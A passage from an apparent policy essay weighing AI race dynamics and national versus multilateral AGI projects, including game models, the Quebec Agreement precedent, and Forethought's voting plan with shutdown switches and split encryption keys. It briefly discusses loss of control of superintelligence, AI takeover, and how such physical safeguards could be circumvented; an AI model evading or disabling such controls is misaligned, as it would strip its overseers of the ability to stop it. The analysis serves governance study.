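| One American and one Chinese project, no more hostile than before | 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 35% |
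| One American and one Chinese project, as hostile as possible | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |

When everyone knows every team's capability, merging five teams into two state projects that are more hostile to each other reduces the danger if enmity stays below about 0.84 and increases it above that.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured enmity on this scale. The model also assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile, but Anthropic probably minds losing to OpenAI less than the United States government minds losing to China. If so, removing the American rivals would do less good than the example suggests, because they are less hostile to each other than the United States and China are. The model also doesn't include a regulator that could punish teams for cutting corners.

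Nationalization would merge the companies and so reduce the number of teams, which in most versions of the model reduces the danger. But government control would probably raise enmity, because losing a military contest is worse than losing customers. The lead would grow if pooling chips helped the United States more than China's response helped China.

Secrecy would also leave the teams knowing less about one another. In the model, this makes the race safer, because a team that does not know it is slightly behind has less reason to gamble. A secret national project might therefore be safer in this respect than companies that advertise every advance. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also destroy the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead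 and even go to war because both expect to win. Governments that know little about a rival may also assume the worst, a possibility the model does not include.

The model also bears on legitimacy, because all of the danger in it comes from how much the teams mind losing. In both columns of the table, the danger disappears if enmity is zero. Someone in Kenya who doesn't care which team wins gains nothing from the teams' hurry but would suffer in the same disaster. If she strongly prefers an American victory, the race may serve her interests, but she has had no say in it.

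### Why a rival might not sit still

The model assumes a race, but the United States and China might do better not to race at all. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing is also a reason against it. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that falls behind has good reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project succeeds. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

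Katzke and Futerman think an American project would face a dilemma over espionage. If Chinese spies can steal its models, the project helps China keep up. If they can't, China may decide that only an attack will stop the project. China would have less reason to attack if it did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to conceal its progress, though the project's energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the Americans would have no time to spare for safety.

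Katzke and Futerman model the choice as a game. If both countries hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. This makes the game a trust dilemma rather than the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, making a race very hard to avoid.

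How much trust the countries need depends on the scores. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. If holding back together were worth only 3 points, *p* would have to be above 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman say their analysis holds even if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint. They are right that the type of game stays the same, but each country would need far more confidence that the other will hold back.

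They propose to create that confidence by verifying that neither country has a superintelligence project. This is the weakest part of their argument. They expect such a project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, but in 2026 the most capable models come from companies that also sell them to the public. An inspector who found a huge data centre would still have to work out what its owners were training. A military project at a special site might be easier to identify, so nationalization could simplify verification, but it could also make the two countries less willing to agree to it.

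Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational for a state but terrible for everyone else. In their example, the United States thinks that if it races, there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of its superintelligence and endanger humanity, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build one and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will race, because 10 percent is less than 20. A country that would survive Chinese dominance reasonably well might much prefer the United States to wait.

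The physicist Arthur Compton faced a similar question when scientists considered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Few governments would make that choice. But a government that would rather risk extinction than defeat has put its own survival first, and it can't claim to represent the foreigners who share the risk.

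Katzke and Futerman also argue that racing would undermine the American government's authority at home. A project in a hurry would develop superintelligence in secret and without public input. The main reason to prefer an American victory is that America is a democracy, and a race would undercut that reason by weakening democratic control.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that gets close to dominance, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps ending with strikes on data centres. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It should deter both sides from a crash programme, because neither could expect to finish one without being sabotaged.

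The deterrence argument depends on states being able to see how close a rival is to superintelligence and stop it in time. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a breakthrough in software might not be, and a mistaken attack could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. The threat of sabotage would also apply to a private company close to superintelligence, but a government project might attract it earlier because its purpose would be clearer.

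Bostrom, who helped create the race model, thinks foreign shareholding could reduce the rivalry. Countries that owned shares in an American AGI company would benefit if it succeeded, and so would members of their elites who had invested their own money. In the model, shares reduce enmity. If the United States and China each owned a fifth of the other's project, kept four fifths of their own, and cared only about money, each would gain a quarter as much from the other's success as from its own, so enmity would fall from 1 to 0.75. With two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 percent to about 33 percent.

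But governments care about more than money. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict sales of powerful AI abroad, and that fear of this might lead China to run its own project even if it trusted American promises to shareholders. He says shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. China also has reason to doubt that its shares would be safe in a crisis, since Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Bostrom claims, more modestly, that rivals have an even stronger incentive to build their own AGI if the alternative is an American national project that gives them neither profits nor votes. This seems right, but the difference may be small.

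### Who wanted to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on the pace of AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Trump refused to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that the United States would stay ahead of China. These events do not fit very well with what supporters of a government project often assume, which is that companies drive the race and a government would slow it.

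Not all the companies agreed. A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues also report. A company that calls for a slower pace also may not slow down itself. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public, and most of the buyers presumably expect it to keep building.

Amodei could have meant what he said and still had good reason to raise the money. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful competitor, so it might want everyone to slow down but keep going until they do. Two such companies face a trust dilemma much like the one between states. They have trouble solving it themselves because competition law limits what rivals may agree to and they can't force anyone else to join.

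A government can solve the domestic part of the race by setting the same rules for every developer, without owning or commanding the companies. By November, Trump had chosen to supervise them but not to limit their pace. His Super Intelligence Force had until the start of February 2027 to make its recommendations, and its leader had already warned about the risk of not being first. It is hard to see why the same officials would have been more cautious if they had been running a national project.

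This is evidence about one administration, and another president might want to slow down. Trump's own policy was mixed, since he had also allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. But a national project would have to survive changes of president. People who support one because they expect it to be cautious are relying on future presidents to share their view of the danger.

Governments do have one advantage over companies in that they can negotiate with other governments. Later in September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The agreement does not limit what either country builds, but neither Amodei nor Altman could have made it on America's behalf.

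Washington reached it while private companies were still developing American AI, so the government evidently did not need a national project to start talking. Controlling a project might help later. A president could order a government laboratory to stop training immediately but might need new legislation to stop a company, and China might find his promises easier to believe if he had that power. But Congress could give a regulator the same power over private companies, and the regulator would not be trying to win the race with an AGI project of its own.

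## Whether a national project can give foreigners a say

A US president who took command of AGI development could still promise other countries a say in its decisions. The value of that promise would depend on whether those countries could see what the project was doing, block any of it, and enforce the promise once the project was powerful. Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet, because a government may share control while it needs help and take it back later, roughly as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

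### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

A British report in 1941 helped persuade American officials that an atomic bomb was possible, but Britain could not spare the resources to build one during the war. On 19 August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec to pool their countries' efforts. In the text, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, the two countries promised never to use the weapon against each other, and not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent". Churchill also accepted that the president could limit Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

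Britain could see only part of the project. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the joint work, but it met just eight times in two years. General Groves used loopholes in the agreement to restrict British scientists to narrow parts of the work. He also refused to tell the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal anything about plutonium chemistry.

Britain had one occasion to use its veto. On 4 July 1945, 12 days before the first bomb test, Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson gave Britain's consent to using the bomb against Japan, and the committee recorded this use as its own decision. Britain was also at war with Japan and wanted the same result, so the episode does not show whether a British refusal would have stopped the bombing.

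The veto also belonged to very few people, and neither British nor American voters knew that the British government had a say over the bomb. A Soviet spy reported details of the agreement to Moscow about two weeks after it was signed. A committee of Congress first heard of the agreement in May 1947, and the British Parliament learned of it when Churchill read it aloud in 1954.

### A promise that Congress could undo

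In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration on the atomic bomb would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find their copy. The British sent a photocopy, but Groves doubted it was genuine until the original turned up many years later. Someone had apparently misfiled it, thinking the project's code name, "Tube Alloys", referred to naval guns or boiler tubes.

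President Truman and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, agreed in November 1945 to require only "prior consultation" instead of consent. Congress went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the bomb under civilian control at home and banned the sharing of secret atomic information with any other country, including allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Most legislators who voted for the Act knew nothing of the promises made to Britain. Members of the joint committee on atomic energy were furious when they learned about the British veto in 1947, and a new arrangement formally abolished the veto in January 1948.

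Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, partly out of resentment at the Act. After the promise failed, Britain regained the partnership by developing its own nuclear weapons, and cooperation resumed when Congress amended the law in 1958.

Congress was entitled to pass the Act. Two leaders cannot bind a legislature with a secret memorandum, and a democracy would be less accountable to its citizens if they could. But the same law that gave American legislators more control over the bomb took away what little control Britain had. Promises to foreigners about AGI could fail in the same way, especially if a president made them privately.

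A public treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to abandon, but a later act of Congress can override a treaty in American law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. Other countries would so need a way to enforce the promise without relying on American goodwill.

### Aschenbrenner's two offers

In the *Situational Awareness* chapter on The Project, Aschenbrenner proposes an inner alliance of democracies that would build superintelligence together, and a broader offer to everyone else. He suggests the alliance "might look like the Quebec Agreement". Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO countries their industry. He thinks the allies would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence.

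He doesn't specify what the allies could check or how. If the Quebec Agreement is the model, they would get limited information, no means of enforcement, and a veto over attacks on third parties. That veto would be valuable, but it would not cover what the AI obeyed or whether to build a more powerful one. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* finds that no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed by May 2026.

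The alliance would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with all other countries, including non-democracies, and commit not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on AI with military uses. Aschenbrenner models this offer on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

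A country that accepted this second offer might get cheap medicines and abundant energy, but it would have no vote on what the project built next. It would also give up its main means of resisting, a project of its own, in exchange for a promise it could not enforce. The offer might still be worth accepting for a country that had no chance of building superintelligence anyway. Its people would be better off, and they would have agreed to something, which is better than having no choice. But if the alternative is to face a hostile superintelligence alone, their agreement does little to authorise the project.

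The nuclear precedent suggests that such offers can shrink. Eisenhower first proposed an international bank to hold nuclear material. The result was the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors have no control over the nuclear powers' weapons.

### A partnership of allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more detailed version of the alliance, in which the United States, its allies and private companies jointly pay for the enormous data centres that frontier AI will need and train the most advanced models there. He ranks this partnership against a project run by a big technology company and one run by a single state, with 1 as the best score.

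| Quality | Company | Single state | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgement, and they don't show how large the gaps between ranks are. He calls a process legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it spreads the benefits of AI broadly. By that definition, a project could score well without giving anyone a say. His better reason for ranking the partnership first is that several democratically accountable governments would take part. That would help authorise the project on behalf of their citizens, provided those governments had some control over it.

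Belfield doubts that foreigners would have much say in a national project. He considers several voting systems and concludes that all of them risk either gridlock or other countries outvoting the United States. He thinks it more likely that the American government would make the decisions and notify or consult its allies. Britain had about the same status after November 1945, when a requirement to consult it replaced the requirement to get its consent.

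The allies would at least see more than Britain did. A joint project would have to tell its members when it planned to train a new model, how long the training would take, and how much computing power and what data it would use. Legislatures in several countries would debate its budget. An American president would find it harder to secretly prepare a surprise attack using AI.

Allies might also gain some influence by threatening to leave. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and several countries have cheap energy. Belfield imagines these countries forming a rival project if the United States excluded them. But he calls that very much a second-best option, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence.

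An ally's threat to leave would weaken as the partnership grew. Belfield proposes putting the data centres in the United States, where American security agencies would protect them. If the early stages went well, chip makers might eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership. An ally that left then would abandon the equipment it had helped pay for and might be unable to buy more.

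### Votes on the Intelsat model

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which allies would have votes. The plan borrows from Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without permission.

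Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project.

| Shareholder | Share | Right to vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founding members together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally among countries and half by population | Unclear for countries that do not join |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

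A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, which include what the AI should obey, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

With 52 percent of the vote, the United States would be about 15 points short of the two thirds needed for a major decision. Without support from later buyers, it would need nearly all the votes of the other founders. Any four founders could also block a major decision by refusing to agree. They could not force the United States to do anything, because it could defeat any proposal with its majority. But they could prevent it from making AGI obey the president, which is a much stronger check than consultation.

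Whether foreigners have a say depends heavily on the requirement that six founders agree. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits this requirement, so a decision needs only two thirds of the votes. The United States could then reach two thirds with the support of a few rich countries that had bought 15 percent of the shares, even if every other founder objected.

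The treaty would also need to specify how to count shares that nobody can vote. Suppose companies bought all the 23 percent available to later buyers, and only shares with votes counted. The United States would then have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5 percent, and could make major decisions alone. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares. Forethought gives the American vote as 52 percent, so it presumably doesn't intend this, but a government seeking more power could exploit such a gap.

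Forethought wants each country's vote to be weighted and fixed. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If votes changed with population, a country with AGI might gain control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

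### Enforcing the votes

A government with superintelligence could ignore a vote, so Forethought adds physical safeguards. The project would keep half its computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

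Dividing a key in this way is a standard technique, and the method Forethought suggests is called Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the key would be the constant term *a*₀ of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

*f*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

Each founder would get the value of *f* at a different point. Six points determine the polynomial and therefore the key, but five are consistent with every possible key, so five founders working together would learn nothing about it.

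The mathematics behind the divided key is reliable, but it protects only a stored copy of the model. To run the model, somebody has to decrypt the weights. Once the founders agreed to run it in an American data centre, officials there might be able to copy the weights or refuse to turn the model off. Specially designed chips might prevent copying. Forethought includes the divided key only "if technically feasible".

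The switches have a similar weakness, because American soldiers could disconnect a switch in Virginia before a prime minister in London used it. The half of the computing power outside the United States would be safer from seizure, because the local government would control the site. Forethought concedes that the United States might never accept the switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If all the foreign founders destroyed their chips, the project would lose up to half its computing power, which would slow it considerably but would not take AGI away from the United States.

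These safeguards would work best during development, when the project still needed every data centre and every founder's share of the key. They would be much weaker against a government that already had a working superintelligence and was willing to break the treaty. Still, the breach would be visible, so other governments would have some warning.

The plan would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought's reason is that nobody knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence, and people may do better after thinking about it with AI's help. Intelsat also began with a temporary agreement.

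A time limit would make the project more legitimate because the founders would not impose their rules on the world forever. But the renegotiation could take place when the United States needed its partners least. If the temporary rules lapsed because the members could not agree on new ones, the country with the most computing power would probably keep control. The treaty would protect the other members better if the existing voting rules and safeguards stayed in force until two thirds of the founders approved new ones.

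### What sharing control would cost

Every additional government with a veto could delay an urgent decision. Forethought worries that bureaucracy might make an international project fall behind its competitors, or handle safety so badly that AI takes over. A US majority on ordinary questions would reduce this danger, though some major decisions, such as whether to deploy a defence against a new cyberweapon, could be urgent too. Delay can also be useful. If the United States wanted to deploy a model that its own tests had not shown to be safe, people everywhere might be glad that four other governments could stop it.

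More members would also give spies more targets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs came to the Manhattan Project with the British mission and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that several American citizens spied on the project too, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies.

Tight security could defeat the purpose of the partnership. Many secret American facilities employ only citizens, sometimes only those born in the country. If an AGI project did the same, foreign governments would have to rely on what American officials told them. To avoid this, the project would need to give foreign inspectors or engineers access to its training runs, but its security staff would probably see them as the biggest risk.

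American voters may not want to share anything. In a September 1949 poll, 72 percent of Americans opposed sharing atomic secrets with England, their closest wartime ally. Forethought thinks other countries could change the US government's mind by offering money, talent and guaranteed chips, or by threatening to withhold them. It argues that the threats might not have to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But that control also makes the plan weak for foreigners, since each concession that makes it easier for a president to sign leaves other countries with less to enforce.

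Forethought prefers this plan to a US-only project, which it considers less legitimate and more likely to lead to dictatorship. But it is unsure about the plan overall and has become more hesitant since first drafting it, partly because it now thinks AI might improve itself less dramatically. In that case, it might be better to leave AGI to well-regulated companies, in which foreigners could also own shares.

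### The people still outside

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9 percent of humanity. Forethought acknowledges that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making all the decisions.

Forethought's choice of founding countries depends more on intelligence ties and bargaining power than on democracy. India and Brazil are democracies, but neither is on the list. Taiwan is also a democracy, and its chip industry gives it bargaining power, but Forethought leaves it out to make China more likely to join later. This selection may be good diplomacy, but it would be hard to explain to an Indian voter why a New Zealander should have a say and she should not.

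The Gini coefficient roughly measures how widely the plan would spread control. It was 0.96 for a project that all Americans controlled equally. If only the founding countries voted, with each group's votes divided equally among its people, it would be about 0.94. If the remaining 33 percent of the shares also carried votes, and everyone outside the founding countries held an equal part of them, it would fall to about 0.60. That is a large improvement by this measure, but the coefficient does not reflect that 52 percent is enough to win every ordinary vote.

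Most of those people would not get even that. If every country were in good standing, Indonesia would receive about 0.2 percent of the shares. Only countries that had contributed more than 1 percent of the investment could sit on the project's board. Indonesia would receive access to AI models and a promise to respect its sovereignty, roughly as in Aschenbrenner's second offer, plus some of the profits.

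Outsiders would also have to obey the project's rules. A country that trained a large model without permission would lose its good standing, and with it all trade related to AI. The members would decide which countries had broken the rules. Someone in Indonesia would therefore live under an AI law that her government had no part in making. A multilateral project could have more power over outsiders than a purely American one, because outsiders would have fewer other countries to trade with.

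The members could correct this without giving up control of AGI itself. Every country in the International Atomic Energy Agency has one vote in its General Conference. A similar assembly could set the rules for good standing and judge disputes about them. Non-members would then have a say over what the project required of them, though not over what its AGI obeyed.
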